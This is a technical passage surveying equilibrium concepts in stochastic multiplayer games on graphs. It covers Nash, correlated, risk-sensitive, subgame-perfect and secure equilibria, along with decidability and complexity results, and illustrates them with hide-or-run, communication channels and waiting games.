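The jump that causes trouble in hide-or-run does not occur with safety objectives. The probability of staying safe forever is the limit of the decreasing probabilities of staying safe for n rounds, so it cannot suddenly fall when strategies approach a limit. For two players with omega-regular objectives, the proof uses threats, as in the turn-based case, and uses the reachability result where threats are not enough. Threats are harder to use when strategies are randomised, because no single round can prove that a player who should toss a coin is always picking heads.

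The problem in the last row still appears to be open at the end of 2026. The evidence is indirect and comes from game theorists, who study the same games with a long-run average of rewards as the payoff. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (November 2026) states that Vieille settled the two-player case in 2000 and that the existence of equilibrium payoffs with three or more players "remains an open and challenging problem". *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) gives a new partial result for absorbing games, in which only one state can ever be left. Solan settled the three-player case of absorbing games in 1999.

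The two questions are close but not identical, since a device that delivers messages ever more rarely meets its Büchi objective even though its average number of deliveries per round is 0. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) also calls the existence question a long-standing open problem for payoffs that are arbitrary measurable functions of the play.

With discounting, the difficulty disappears. Fink and Takahashi proved that every finite stochastic game with discounted payoffs has an exact equilibrium, in which the players' probabilities depend only on the current state, as *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025) recalls. Suppose that in hide-or-run each round of delay multiplies the value of getting home by β < 1. Let v be the value of the game to the runner and x the probability with which she runs. In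 equilibrium the thrower must be indifferent between throwing, which gives her 1 − x, and waiting, which gives her x + (1 − x)βv. Setting both equal to v gives

v = 1 / (1 + √(1 − β)) and x = 1 − v.

For β = 0.99, she runs with probability about 0.09 and the game's value to her is 0.91. For β = 0.9999, the probability is about 0.01 and the value is about 0.99. As β approaches 1, the equilibrium strategy approaches "never run", which is her worst strategy in the game without discounting.

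### Questions no algorithm can answer

Randomness also makes it harder to decide whether a game has an equilibrium with a required payoff. With pure strategies and no chance moves, this constrained existence problem was always decidable, although it sometimes required a great deal of computation. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, proved that with chance moves it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every game. This holds even for turn-based games in which the only requirement is that one given player wins with probability 1. Their earlier version, *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2009), proved this for pure strategies and left the randomised case open.

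Turn-based games with chance moves always have an equilibrium, and an algorithm can find one. Ummels and Wojtczak point out that everybody may lose in the equilibrium it finds, even when another would let everybody win.

The proof encodes a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose memory consists of two whole-number counters. Its program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, test whether a counter is zero, jump to another instruction, or halt. Such machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can, so no algorithm can determine in general whether one halts.

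Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, use a version with only three players, called 0, A and B, whose goals are LTL formulas. It works in outline like this:

1. Player 0 claims to run the machine and wants it never to halt. At each step she announces the value c of a counter by going round a loop c times. Each pass multiplies the probability of a certain ending by 1/2 for the first counter, or by 1/3 for the second, so the number c becomes the probability 1/2^c or 1/3^c.
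2. Chance moves combine the endings of two successive steps. If the first counter was c and should now be c + 1, the new probability must be exactly half the old one. Any difference d between the correct and the announced probability shifts some winning probability from A to B or back. In simplified form, A wins with probability 1/2 + d and B with probability 1/6 − d.
3. At every step, A can leave the game and win with probability 1/2, and B can leave and win with probability 1/6. If d is negative, A gains by leaving, and if d is positive, B does.

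Player 0 must therefore announce every counter correctly in any equilibrium where she wins with probability 1. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when the machine runs forever. The construction relies on A and B having opposite interests, so that two "at least" conditions together force an equality.

Three features of these games are essential.

Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, note that the problem for concurrent games stays undecidable with chance moves alone or with randomised strategies alone. They know it to be decidable only when the game has no chance moves and the players may not randomise.

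The construction encodes the counters in the winning probabilities of A and B, so it needs payoffs strictly between 0 and 1. This encoding is impossible if we specify for each player whether they must win with probability 1 or lose with probability 1. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that this version of the problem is decidable, with a complexity between P and PSPACE depending on the objectives.

Player 0 needs unlimited memory because it has to remember numbers that may grow forever. The problem stays undecidable even if strategies must use finite memory, because a machine that halts can run for any length of time first. Fixing a limit on memory in advance does help.

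The number of players seems to matter less. Hyland and colleagues say that Ummels and Wojtczak's proof for pure strategies needed nine players. They dispute a later proof for five, and their own result covers three, though with LTL goals.

| Restriction on the equilibrium or the game | Constrained existence |
|---|---|
| None | undecidable |
| Finite memory, with no limit on its size | undecidable |
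| Memory limit given in advance, pure strategies, LTL goals | PSPACE-complete |
| Randomised strategies without memory | NP-hard, usually in PSPACE |
| Pure strategies without memory | usually NP-complete |
| Every player wins or loses with probability 1 | from P to PSPACE |
| Neither chance moves nor randomising | decidable (previous section) |

Hyland and colleagues show that an algorithm can always decide whether a given finite-memory profile is a Nash equilibrium, in doubly exponential time for LTL goals. A designer who already has a candidate protocol can therefore test it, but no algorithm can solve E-Nash for every system with chance moves.

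### Equilibria without memory

A stationary strategy may randomise but depends only on the current state. The coin-tossing devices in the channel game use such strategies. Stationary strategies are easy to build into a controller and make constrained existence decidable, so they are an obvious fallback.

Restricting players to memoryless or pure strategies can rule out equilibria in which player 0 wins. Ummels and Wojtczak (2009) give one game with an equilibrium in which player 0 wins for certain but which needs memory, because two other players must each pass up an exit once and take it at the next opportunity. In a second game, the equilibrium needs randomisation. The following version uses the same idea. First player 1 and then player 2 may stop the game; whoever does so wins with probability 1/2, and player 0 loses. If neither stops it, player 0 wins and chooses which of the other two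 wins with her. If she tosses a fair coin, players 1 and 2 each win with probability 1/2, so neither gains by stopping. If she uses a pure strategy, one of the other two will get nothing if the game continues, so that player stops it.

Henzinger and Thejaswini object that memoryless strategies make little sense for a robot, because it would have to do the same thing every time it returned to a place. Randomising lets the robot act differently on different visits, but it must use the same probabilities each time and still cannot keep track of a task.

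Even stationary equilibria are hard to compute exactly, because their probabilities solve polynomial equations and may be irrational. Ummels and Wojtczak show that the problem is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number. Nobody knows how many digits this comparison may need, or whether it can be decided in NP or even in the polynomial hierarchy.

Asadi, Brice and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-Player Stochastic Graph Games*, therefore look for stationary ε-equilibria with the required payoffs, in turn-based games with chance moves and any number of players. Their algorithm guesses a solution and checks it with the help of an NP solver. If an equilibrium with the required payoffs exists, their bound guarantees one whose probabilities may be as small as about 1/2^(2ⁿ) for an input of size n. An ordinary binary fraction that small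 would need about 2ⁿ digits, so the algorithm writes the guess in floating-point notation, which stores the exponent in only about n digits. The decision problem remains NP-hard even with an error of ε allowed.

### Approximate answers for games that end

Henzinger and Thejaswini drop the restriction on memory and give the first algorithm for approximate constrained existence with arbitrary strategies. They consider stopping games, which reach a final state with probability 1 whatever the players do, with payoffs that depend only on that state. Hide-or-run is not a stopping game, because the players can hide and wait forever. It would become one if darkness could end the game in each round with some small probability. Exact constrained existence is undecidable even for stopping games.

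The algorithm must answer yes if there is a Nash equilibrium with the required payoffs. It must answer no if there is not even an ε-equilibrium whose payoffs come within ε of the required ones. In between, either answer is acceptable. It uses three ideas:

1. **A cut-off.** Let N be the number of non-final states and p the smallest positive probability of any chance move. From every state, the game ends within N steps with probability at least p^N, so it survives kN steps with probability at most (1 − p^N)^k. For large k what happens later hardly matters, and the players can switch to stationary strategies.
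2. **A short summary of a profile.** For each player, the algorithm keeps two numbers: her expected payoff, and the most she could get by deviating. A profile is an ε-equilibrium exactly when the second number exceeds the first by at most ε for every player.
3. **A grid.** The algorithm works backwards from the cut-off. From the summaries possible after a step it computes those possible before it, and rounds them to small cubes so that the list stays finite. The cubes are small enough to keep the total rounding error below ε/2.

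The running time is exponential in the size of the game but polynomial in the number of digits of ε. The exponential comes from the cut-off. With 10 non-final states, p = 1/2, payoffs between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula of Henzinger and Thejaswini gives k = 6,842, which means 68,420 steps. Ten more states would multiply k by about a thousand.

Henzinger and Thejaswini also prove that the approximate problem is PSPACE-hard, even for turn-based games and pure strategies. It is not known whether polynomial memory is enough, or whether the problem is decidable for games that may go on forever. The second question matters more here, since most reactive systems have no natural end.

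### Correlated equilibrium

All the strategies so far randomise independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint move at random from a distribution that everybody knows, and privately recommends to each player her own part of it. No player may gain by disobeying, given what her recommendation tells her about the others. For a game with a single round, let μ(a) be the probability of the joint move a and u_i(a) player i's payoff. The condition is that for every player i, every action b that the mediator may recommend to her and every alternative b′,

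Σ μ(b, a_−i) · [u_i(b, a_−i) − u_i(b′, a_−i)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the actions a_−i of the other players.

As an example, suppose two devices each send one urgent message, at low or high power. High power makes a device's own message more likely to arrive and the other's less likely. The table gives the probability that each message arrives.

| | Device 2: low | Device 2: high |
|---|---|---|
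| Device 1: low | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| Device 1: high | 0.7, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one device uses high power and the other low, and their messages arrive with probability 0.7 and 0.2 respectively. In the third, each device chooses low power with probability 2/3, and each message arrives with probability about 0.467.

Now suppose a mediator recommends (low, low) with probability 1/2, and (high, low) and (low, high) with probability 1/4 each.

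- A device told "high" knows that the other was told "low". Obeying gives 0.7 and disobeying gives 0.6.
- A device told "low" knows that the other was told "low" with probability 2/3 and "high" with probability 1/3. Obeying gives 2/3 · 0.6 + 1/3 · 0.2 ≈ 0.467, and disobeying gives 2/3 · 0.7 ≈ 0.467.

Neither device gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Each message arrives with probability 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.25 · 0.7 + 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.525, which is better than in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, and the sum of 1.05 is higher than in any of the three Nash equilibria. The gain comes from avoiding (high, high), which would have positive probability if both devices randomised independently. The recommendations must be private, because a device that knew the other had been told "low" would always choose high power.

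Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator draws each player's action independently, so correlated equilibrium is the weaker requirement. It is also easier to compute. The conditions above are linear in the unknown probabilities μ(a), so a linear program finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff in time polynomial in the size of the table. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium contain products of different players' probabilities. Finding one is PPAD-hard even with two players and a single round, and Ummels and Wojtczak recall that it is NP-hard to decide whether one gives a player at least a required payoff.

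In a game on a graph, the mediator can send recommendations once at the start or in every round. Recommendations in every round allow general existence results that are not known for independent players. According to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Solan and Vieille (2002) proved existence for long-run average payoffs and any number of players. Flesch (2023), in *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions*, treats the same notion for general payoffs. A public signal, such as a random number that all the players see, is a weaker device. Munk and Solan prove that approximate equilibria with such signals exist in two classes of absorbing games.

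These results are approximate, and hide-or-run has no exact correlated equilibrium, even with a mediator. The runner can ignore her recommendations and win with probability as near 1 as she likes, so in an exact correlated equilibrium she would have to win with probability 1. But then the thrower could gain by ignoring his recommendations and using the reply from the proof above.

In the channel game, C and its mirror image are both good schedules, but the devices fail if they pick different ones. They can avoid this by using one public coin toss at the start to choose between the two schedules.

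Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Santos brought correlated equilibria into probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely a system with chance moves is to satisfy a temporal-logic property. In 2022 they added them to PRISM-games, a model checker for concurrent stochastic games. The tool works backwards through the game and solves a one-round game in each state, with the values of the next states as payoffs. For correlated equilibria, each one-round game can be solved as a linear program. They found that this was faster than computing Nash equilibria and could improve the players' joint result. The tool can also look for the equilibrium with the smallest gap between the best-off and worst-off players. However, a user has to justify assuming a mediator. A base station or a shared clock can be the mediator in a wireless network, but competing firms may have nobody they all trust to make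 private recommendations.

### Players who do not average

All the payoffs in this section so far are averages, so a player is indifferent between a certain payoff of 1/2 and an even chance of 0 or 1. In a risk-sensitive equilibrium, each player maximises a risk measure instead, a number that also reflects her attitude to uncertainty. No player can raise her own measure by deviating alone. Brice studies the two extreme attitudes:

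- An extreme pessimist counts only the worst payoff that can occur with positive probability.
- An extreme optimist counts only the best payoff that can occur with positive probability.

If a play can only be won or lost, a pessimistic player is satisfied when she wins with probability 1, while an optimistic player is satisfied when she wins with positive probability.

With these attitudes, hide-or-run has an equilibrium after all. In one equilibrium, the runner runs with probability 1/2 in each round, and the thrower, while he has the snowball, throws with probability 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The probability that he never throws is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, which is about 0.29.

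- The runner cannot win with probability 1. If she ever runs, he may hit her, and if she always hides, there is a 29 percent chance that she stays there forever. A pessimist therefore has nothing to gain by deviating. An optimist already has a chance of winning.
- The thrower cannot win with probability 1 either, because the runner gets home with probability at least 1/2 whatever he does. If he is an optimist, he already has a chance of hitting her.

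The same profile is thus an equilibrium for all four combinations of attitudes.

Brice proves that for turn-based games with chance moves and payoffs in final states, constrained existence is NP-complete when players are extreme pessimists or optimists, and P-complete when all of them are optimists. With expected payoffs, the same problem is undecidable. Extreme pessimists and optimists consider only which outcomes are possible, not how likely each one is, so winning probabilities can no longer encode a counter. The case where all players are optimists resembles Büchi objectives, because an additional possible outcome never hurts an optimist, just as a longer tour never hurts a player who wants some state to recur.

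Henzinger and Thejaswini extend the NP-completeness result to concurrent stopping games. Punishment is harder there because players who move at once cannot coordinate their random choices against a deviator as a single opponent could. A recent theorem shows that they can punish her just as well with separate strategies that need no memory. The memory needed for the equilibrium itself is also harder to bound, because the players must keep track of the set of players whose planned payoff still has to remain possible, and with many players there could be exponentially many such sets. Henzinger and Thejaswini show that with p players the number of sets is at most p² + 1 times the size of the game. One set can lead to several only where many players randomise at once, and the table of joint moves is already large there.

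The extreme attitudes give decidability, but they ignore large differences in probability. An extreme pessimist would rather have 1 euro for certain than a million euros with probability 0.999999 and nothing otherwise. An extreme optimist would give up a certain 999,999 euros for a one-in-a-billion chance of a million. In the example of the two urgent messages, a pessimist is indifferent among all four joint moves, since no message is ever certain to arrive, while an optimist objects only to (high, high). Neither distinguishes between the probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, which were central to the example. Pessimism is more plausible for a component that must meet a safety requirement with probability 1, because its designer considers all lower probabilities equally bad.

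Henzinger and Thejaswini themselves call the extreme measures a "strong idealisation" of what players want, and suggest value at risk as a more moderate measure. A player ignores bad payoffs whose total probability is below some tolerance, for example 1 percent, and counts the worst of the rest. Whether constrained existence is decidable for this measure is open. The undecidability proofs depend on numerical probabilities, which the tolerance brings back.

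## Subgame-perfect equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a non-credible threat, one that nobody would carry out. In Brice's example, two people earn money only if both sign a document. The equilibrium in which neither ever signs relies on the second person refusing even after the first has signed.

Brice also describes a car park whose only entrance is too narrow for two cars. Departing cars go first, queues on both sides alternate, and if anyone pushes in, all the other cars stop forever. No driver gains by pushing in, so the protocol is a Nash equilibrium. But the other drivers also want to get home, so they would not block the entrance forever to punish one driver. In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed subgame-perfect equilibrium, which allows only threats that the players would have no reason to abandon.

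### An equilibrium after every history

After a history h, player i continues with the strategy σ_i|h, defined by σ_i|h(h′) = σ_i(hh′). A profile σ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history h, the strategies σ_i|h form a Nash equilibrium of the game that continues from h. These histories include those that σ never produces, even those that arise only if several players deviate. The start of the game is also a history, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

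In the signing example, once the first person has signed, the second person wins by signing and loses by refusing, so she signs in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The first person therefore wins by signing and loses by refusing, so he signs too. Subgame-perfect equilibria can differ only in what the second person does after the first refuses, when she loses either way.

In the channel game, all four profiles are subgame-perfect:

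- In A, each device goes on sending after any history, so the other can never deliver again whatever it does.
- In B, device 1 delivers in every round after any history, and device 2 cannot change its own result.
- In C, the schedule depends only on the number of the round, so both devices deliver forever after any history.
- In D, both deliver forever if no wrong state has occurred. After a wrong state, they play A.

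A subgame-perfect equilibrium can therefore still have the outcome in which both devices fail, but the refinement does rule out some Nash equilibria. Suppose both devices follow C until a wrong state occurs, and from then on both send in odd rounds and wait in even ones. This is a Nash equilibrium because both devices win. After a wrong state, however, either device could win by sending in even rounds instead, so the profile is not subgame-perfect.

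Every play of the channel game is still the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. The devices follow the play, and if either departs from it, both send forever. This threat is credible because sending forever is a Nash equilibrium after every history. The threat is also credible in the three-device version, since no device gains by stopping alone.

These threats are credible because a device that cannot win gets the same payoff whatever it does. The finer payoffs from an earlier section change this by rewarding a failing device for eventually falling silent. Under those payoffs, D is still a Nash equilibrium, since both devices deliver forever, but it is no longer subgame-perfect, because after a wrong state either device would do better to fall silent. B and C remain subgame-perfect.

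### When one exists

Every turn-based game with omega-regular objectives and no chance moves has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as Ummels proved in 2006. For parity objectives, one can prove this by deleting moves:

1. For each player i, compute the winning region W_i and fix one memoryless strategy that wins from every state in it.
2. In player i's own states inside W_i, delete every move except the one this strategy uses. Player i now wins every remaining play that enters W_i.
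3. The other players' winning regions may have grown, because their opponents have fewer moves. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.

Any play in the remaining graph is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A player who loses on it never enters her winning region, so she has kept all her moves. If she deviates, the others can still keep her from winning by using only the remaining moves. They have no reason to stop punishing her, because those inside their own winning regions win while they punish, and if anyone else stops, the others punish him and he loses. In the signing example, the first round of deletions fixes the second person's signature, and the first person's winning region then grows to include the start.

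This proof fails for concurrent games for the same reason as the one for Nash equilibria. In the earlier game, player 3 either stops or lets players 1 and 2 play matching pennies. Stopping is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, but the game has no pure subgame-perfect equilibrium because matching pennies has no pure Nash equilibrium. Replacing matching pennies with hide-or-run gives a game with no subgame-perfect equilibrium even if the players may randomise, because hide-or-run has no Nash equilibrium even then.

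Chance moves can also prevent a subgame-perfect equilibrium from existing, even when players take turns. For example, in one waiting game, two players alternately choose to stop or wait, starting with player 1. When someone stops, a lottery decides who wins.

| What happens | Player 1 wins with probability | Player 2 wins with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Player 2 stops | 2/3 | 2/3 |
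| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the game had a subgame-perfect equilibrium, possibly with randomised strategies. There are two cases:

- Player 1 stops with positive probability at some turn. Waiting must then be worth at most 1/3 to her. If player 2 stopped with positive probability at any later turn, she could wait until after that turn and then stop, which would be worth more than 1/3. So player 2 never stops from then on. Since player 1 can always secure 1/3, she must eventually stop with probability 1, which leaves player 2 with 1/3. He could have had 2/3 by stopping at his next turn.
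- Player 1 never stops. Player 2 then wins for certain by never stopping either, so player 1 gets 0. She could have had 1/3 by stopping.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. The game does have a Nash equilibrium, in which player 2 always stops and player 1 waits at her first turn but stops at all later ones. Her threat to stop later is not credible, because she would then do better to wait for him to stop.

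The game also has approximate subgame-perfect equilibria. Suppose player 2 always stops and player 1 stops with a small probability δ at each turn. Player 2 cannot gain by deviating, because if he waited forever, player 1 would eventually stop and player 2 would get only 1/3. Player 1 can gain at most δ/3 by deviating.

Chance matters here only because it produces payoffs between 0 and 1. The argument is the same if the players receive fixed payoffs of 1/3 and 2/3 instead of lotteries. Bruyère presents the game with long-run average rewards and credits it to Solan and Vieille (2003).

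### The negotiation function

To find all the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria in a turn-based game, we can label each state with the payoff on which its owner can insist. In a win-or-lose game the label is 0 or 1, and a play satisfies the labels if the owner of every visited state with label 1 wins. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2021), in *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games*, call the rule that raises the labels the negotiation function. It works like this:

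1. Start with the label 0 everywhere. Every play satisfies these labels.
2. For each state v with owner i, ask what payoff player i can secure from v if the others may punish her only in ways that respect the current labels. After every history, their plan must lead to a play that satisfies the labels, provided that player i goes along with it from then on. The answer is the new label of v.
3. Repeat until no label changes.

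In the first round, the other players may use any strategy against player i, so a state has label 1 exactly when it lies in its owner's winning region. The plays that satisfy these labels are the outcomes of Nash equilibria, as in the punishment condition for turn-based games. Later rounds exclude threats that would require a punisher to give up a payoff he can secure. Once the labels stop changing, the plays that satisfy them are exactly the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria.

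The next example adds a third player to one of Brice's. Courier 1 holds a parcel in state a, courier 2 holds it in state b, and courier 3 holds it in state c. Each can keep the parcel or pass it on, and courier 3 would pass it to the customer. All three win if the customer gets it.

| Round | Label of a | Label of b | Label of c | Plays that satisfy the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all |
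| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | courier 1 keeps it, courier 2 keeps it, or the customer gets it |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | courier 1 keeps it, or the customer gets it |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | the customer gets it |

Courier 3 can deliver the parcel alone, so c gets the label 1 in round 1. In that round, courier 2 cannot count on a delivery, because courier 3 might keep the parcel. Keeping the parcel is no longer an allowed punishment in round 2, so courier 2 can then insist on winning. Courier 1 can do the same in round 3, and the labels do not change in round 4.

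If courier 3 earns his fee whether or not he delivers, he can keep the parcel without losing anything. The labels of a and b then stay at 0, and all four outcomes are subgame-perfect.

In one direction, the proof starts from a subgame-perfect equilibrium and labels each state with the worst payoff its owner gets over all histories that end there. Every continuation satisfies these labels, and no player can secure more than her label against the others' strategies, so the negotiation function leaves the labels unchanged. For the converse, the players follow a given play that satisfies the labels, and after each deviation they switch to an allowed punishment of the deviator.

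In the waiting game with fixed payoffs, the labels rise until no play can satisfy them. In round 1, player 1 insists on 1/3 and player 2 on 2/3. After player 1 waits, both players can get these amounts only if player 2 stops, so in round 2 player 1 insists on 2/3. Stopping would give her only 1/3, so she can no longer threaten to stop. Player 2 can therefore wait forever, and in round 3 he insists on 1. No play gives player 2 a payoff of 1 and player 1 at least 2/3, so the labels become infinite, which means the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

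### How hard the search is

Until 2021, the best known algorithm for the constrained existence problem in parity games used automata on infinite trees and took exponential time. The known lower bound was only NP-hardness. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2021) proved in *On the Complexity of SPEs in Parity Games* that the problem is NP-complete.

Their algorithm guesses the labels, a play that satisfies them, and how the other players respond if a state's owner deviates. These responses are short to describe because the other players need only one planned play from each state. In a game with n states, each planned play has a beginning and a repeating cycle with at most n³ + 2n² states in total, so the algorithm can check its guesses in polynomial time. Any labels that the negotiation function leaves unchanged will do, so the algorithm need not find the lowest ones.

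In turn-based parity games, the constrained problem is NP-complete for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria, so ruling out non-credible threats does not raise the complexity class. It might for Büchi objectives, where the problem is in P for Nash equilibria but Brice lists the subgame-perfect version as open. Brice and colleagues show that deciding whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium of a parity game satisfies a given LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary LTL model checking.

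With long-run average rewards, the labels may rise forever without reaching a final value, so repeatedly updating them may never finish. Brice still proves that the constrained problem is NP-complete for these games. With chance moves, the problem is undecidable, as it is for Nash equilibria.

### Preferences given by automata

Some players distinguish more outcomes than winning and losing. In *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026) let each player divide the plays into finitely many classes, each recognised by a deterministic parity automaton. The player's preferences between classes can form any relation, even one with a cycle. For example, if a single player chooses between a and b and prefers each to the other, the player always has a reason to deviate, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

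If the preferences are transitive and contain no such cycles, a turn-based game always has a Nash equilibrium but may have no subgame-perfect one. The waiting game is an example with three classes of outcomes and no numerical payoffs. From best to worst, player 1 ranks the outcomes as player 2 stopping, player 1 stopping, and nobody stopping. Player 2 ranks them as nobody stopping, player 2 stopping, and player 1 stopping.

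The constrained existence problem has these complexities for turn-based games:

| Equilibrium | Any number of classes | Fixed number of classes per player |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Subgame-perfect | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete, already for three |

Requiring subgame perfection does increase the complexity here. The upper bound comes from a game between Prover, who tries to show that a suitable equilibrium exists, and Challenger, who acts for all the players. Prover announces a payoff for each player and then proposes moves one at a time. Challenger accepts each move or makes the player whose turn it is deviate. After a deviation, Prover must announce new payoffs that do not make the deviator better off.

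If the deviations stop, Prover wins when the play yields the announced payoffs. If a single player deviates infinitely often, Prover wins unless that player gets a payoff she prefers to the announced one. If several players deviate infinitely often, Prover wins automatically, because an equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by a single player. The game must also track the states of the automata, which makes it exponentially large.

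### Weak subgame-perfect equilibrium

Suppose that in the waiting game player 1 always waits and player 2 always stops. Player 1 would lose by stopping. If player 2 waits a hundred times and then stops, he still gets 2/3, and he gains only if he waits forever.

A weak subgame-perfect equilibrium requires only that, after every history, no player can gain by switching to a strategy that differs from her own at finitely many histories. This profile of the waiting game is such an equilibrium. To verify such an equilibrium, it is enough to check changes at a single history. If no player can ever gain from a single change, we can undo the changes in a finite deviation one by one, starting with the longest history, without lowering the deviator's payoff. Undoing the last change restores her original strategy, so the deviation gained her nothing.

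Bruyère, Le Roux and colleagues (2016) prove in *On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria* that weak subgame-perfect equilibria exist in turn-based games with finitely many possible outcomes, and in turn-based games on finite graphs where no finite beginning of a play affects its outcome. Brice (2026) adapts the labelling method to weak equilibria in *The Weak Negotiation Function* and proves that their constrained existence problem is NP-complete for long-run average rewards. He also hopes that the technique will help to prove a conjecture that every such game, like the waiting game, has approximate subgame-perfect equilibria in randomised strategies.

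Weak and full subgame-perfect equilibria coincide in games that end within a bounded number of moves, and in games where a payoff cannot jump upwards in the limit. Bruyère and colleagues call the latter condition upper-semicontinuity, which is correct for costs, but the term for payoffs is lower-semicontinuity. Reachability objectives satisfy the condition because a player who reaches her target does so after finitely many moves, but safety and Büchi objectives do not.

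The weak notion therefore requires very little when goals must be met infinitely often. In the channel game, the profile in which both devices always wait satisfies it, since a device that sends only finitely many times before returning to waiting does not deliver infinitely often. But this profile is not even a Nash equilibrium, because either device could win by always sending.

Bruyère and colleagues suggest a setting in which only finite deviations matter. If a supervisor punishes each deviation with a small fixed probability, it will eventually punish anyone who deviates forever. They compare this to the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent, which temporarily cuts the bandwidth of users who break the rules. A designer who relies on weak subgame-perfect equilibrium needs such a supervisor, and it must be able to detect deviations.

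### Rational players who have just blundered

Subgame-perfect equilibrium assumes that players will act rationally even after a history that no rational player would have produced. Suppose player 1 can either take a certain win, in which case player 2 loses, or pass. If she passes, player 2 can stop, in which case he wins with probability 0.9 and she loses, or he can hand the move back to her. She then chooses between an outcome where she wins with probability 1/2 and he wins for certain, and one where both lose.

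In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 would choose the better result at the end, so player 2 would return the move to her. But player 2 gets to move only if player 1 has just given up a certain win for at most a 1/2 chance of winning. If he thinks the probability that she will blunder again is above 10 percent, he should stop.

The objection does not affect the signing example, because when the second person decides, the first has acted sensibly by signing and has no moves left. It matters when a player has acted against her own interest and still has moves to make, which can happen almost anywhere in a game that goes on forever.

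Selten replied in 1975 by treating deviations as independent mistakes that every player occasionally makes, so that one mistake gives the others no information about the next. This fits a device that sends in the wrong round because of a brief electrical fault, but not a device with a programming error, which will probably make the same mistake again. Players who have seen the same device deviate many times should stop expecting it to return to its strategy, but subgame-perfect equilibrium requires them to keep expecting this after every history.

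One can also read the equilibrium as a property of a published plan instead of a prediction about people. In the channel game, the two programmers write down what their devices will do after every history, before any mistake can happen. If the published profile is subgame-perfect, neither programmer can gain by changing the instructions for any situation, as long as the other program follows the standard from then on. This answers the objection for a designer who controls or certifies the programs. But when devices come from unknown manufacturers, a deviation may be evidence that the other program does not follow the standard at all.

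## Secure, doomsday and strong secure equilibria

A player who deviates from a Nash equilibrium never gains, but can still harm other players. In the channel game, device 2 can ruin profile B for device 1 by sending, and device 1 can ruin profile C for device 2 by sending in every round. Neither deviation leaves the deviator better or worse off, so Nash equilibrium permits both. Secure, doomsday and strong secure equilibria must also withstand players who harm each other whenever they can do so without harming themselves.

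### Winning first, harming second

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński (2006), in *Games with secure equilibria*, give each of two players a secondary goal. Player 1 wants above all to win, and if two outcomes are equally good for her, she prefers the one in which player 2 loses. She therefore ranks the payoff vectors

(1, 0) > (1, 1) > (0, 0) > (0, 1),

and player 2 ranks them (0, 1) > (1, 1) > (0, 0) > (1, 0). A profile is a secure equilibrium if neither player can reach a vector she ranks higher by deviating alone. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium in which any deviation that lowers the other player's payoff also lowers the deviator's own.

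With win-or-lose payoffs, twice a player's own payoff minus the other's expresses this ranking as a single number. For player 1, it gives 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the four vectors above. The secure equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the game with these numbers as payoffs. No such formula works for all games with numerical payoffs, because a player's smallest gain would have to outweigh any harm to the other player.

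| Profile | Payoff vector | Free way to harm the other device | Secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | none, since both already fail | yes |
| B | (1, 0) | device 2 always sends | no |
| C | (1, 1) | either device always sends | no |
| D | (1, 1) | none, since a device that causes a wrong state never delivers again | yes |

C and D have the same outcome, so security depends on what the strategies prescribe after a deviation. In a Nash equilibrium, threats only have to stop losers from winning. The threats in D also deter a winner from harming the other device, because she would then lose. A secure equilibrium can still be a bad one, as in profile A, where the two devices block each other forever and so cannot harm each other further.

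Device 1's strategy in D guarantees G F s2 → G F s1, so device 1 succeeds on every play where device 2 does. Chatterjee and colleagues call such a strategy retaliating. Always sending is also retaliating, because device 2 then never succeeds. This is the flaw in the weakened specification from the section on Nash equilibrium. A secure equilibrium in which both players win consists of two retaliating strategies that together meet both objectives.

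### The best secure payoff for two players

In a turn-based game with two players, every state has a secure equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as any other secure equilibrium there. To find its payoff, call a strategy of player 1 strongly winning if it guarantees that she wins and player 2 loses. Exactly one side wins a turn-based zero-sum game, so either player 1 has a strongly winning strategy from a given state or player 2 has a retaliating one. Each state therefore belongs to exactly one of four sets:

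- W₁₀: player 1 has a strongly winning strategy.
- W₀₁: player 2 has a strongly winning strategy.
- W₁₁: neither has one, and some play on which both win never enters W₁₀ or W₀₁.
- W₀₀: all other states.

The indices give the best secure payoff. We can check this for prefix-independent objectives, and the product with automata covers the rest.

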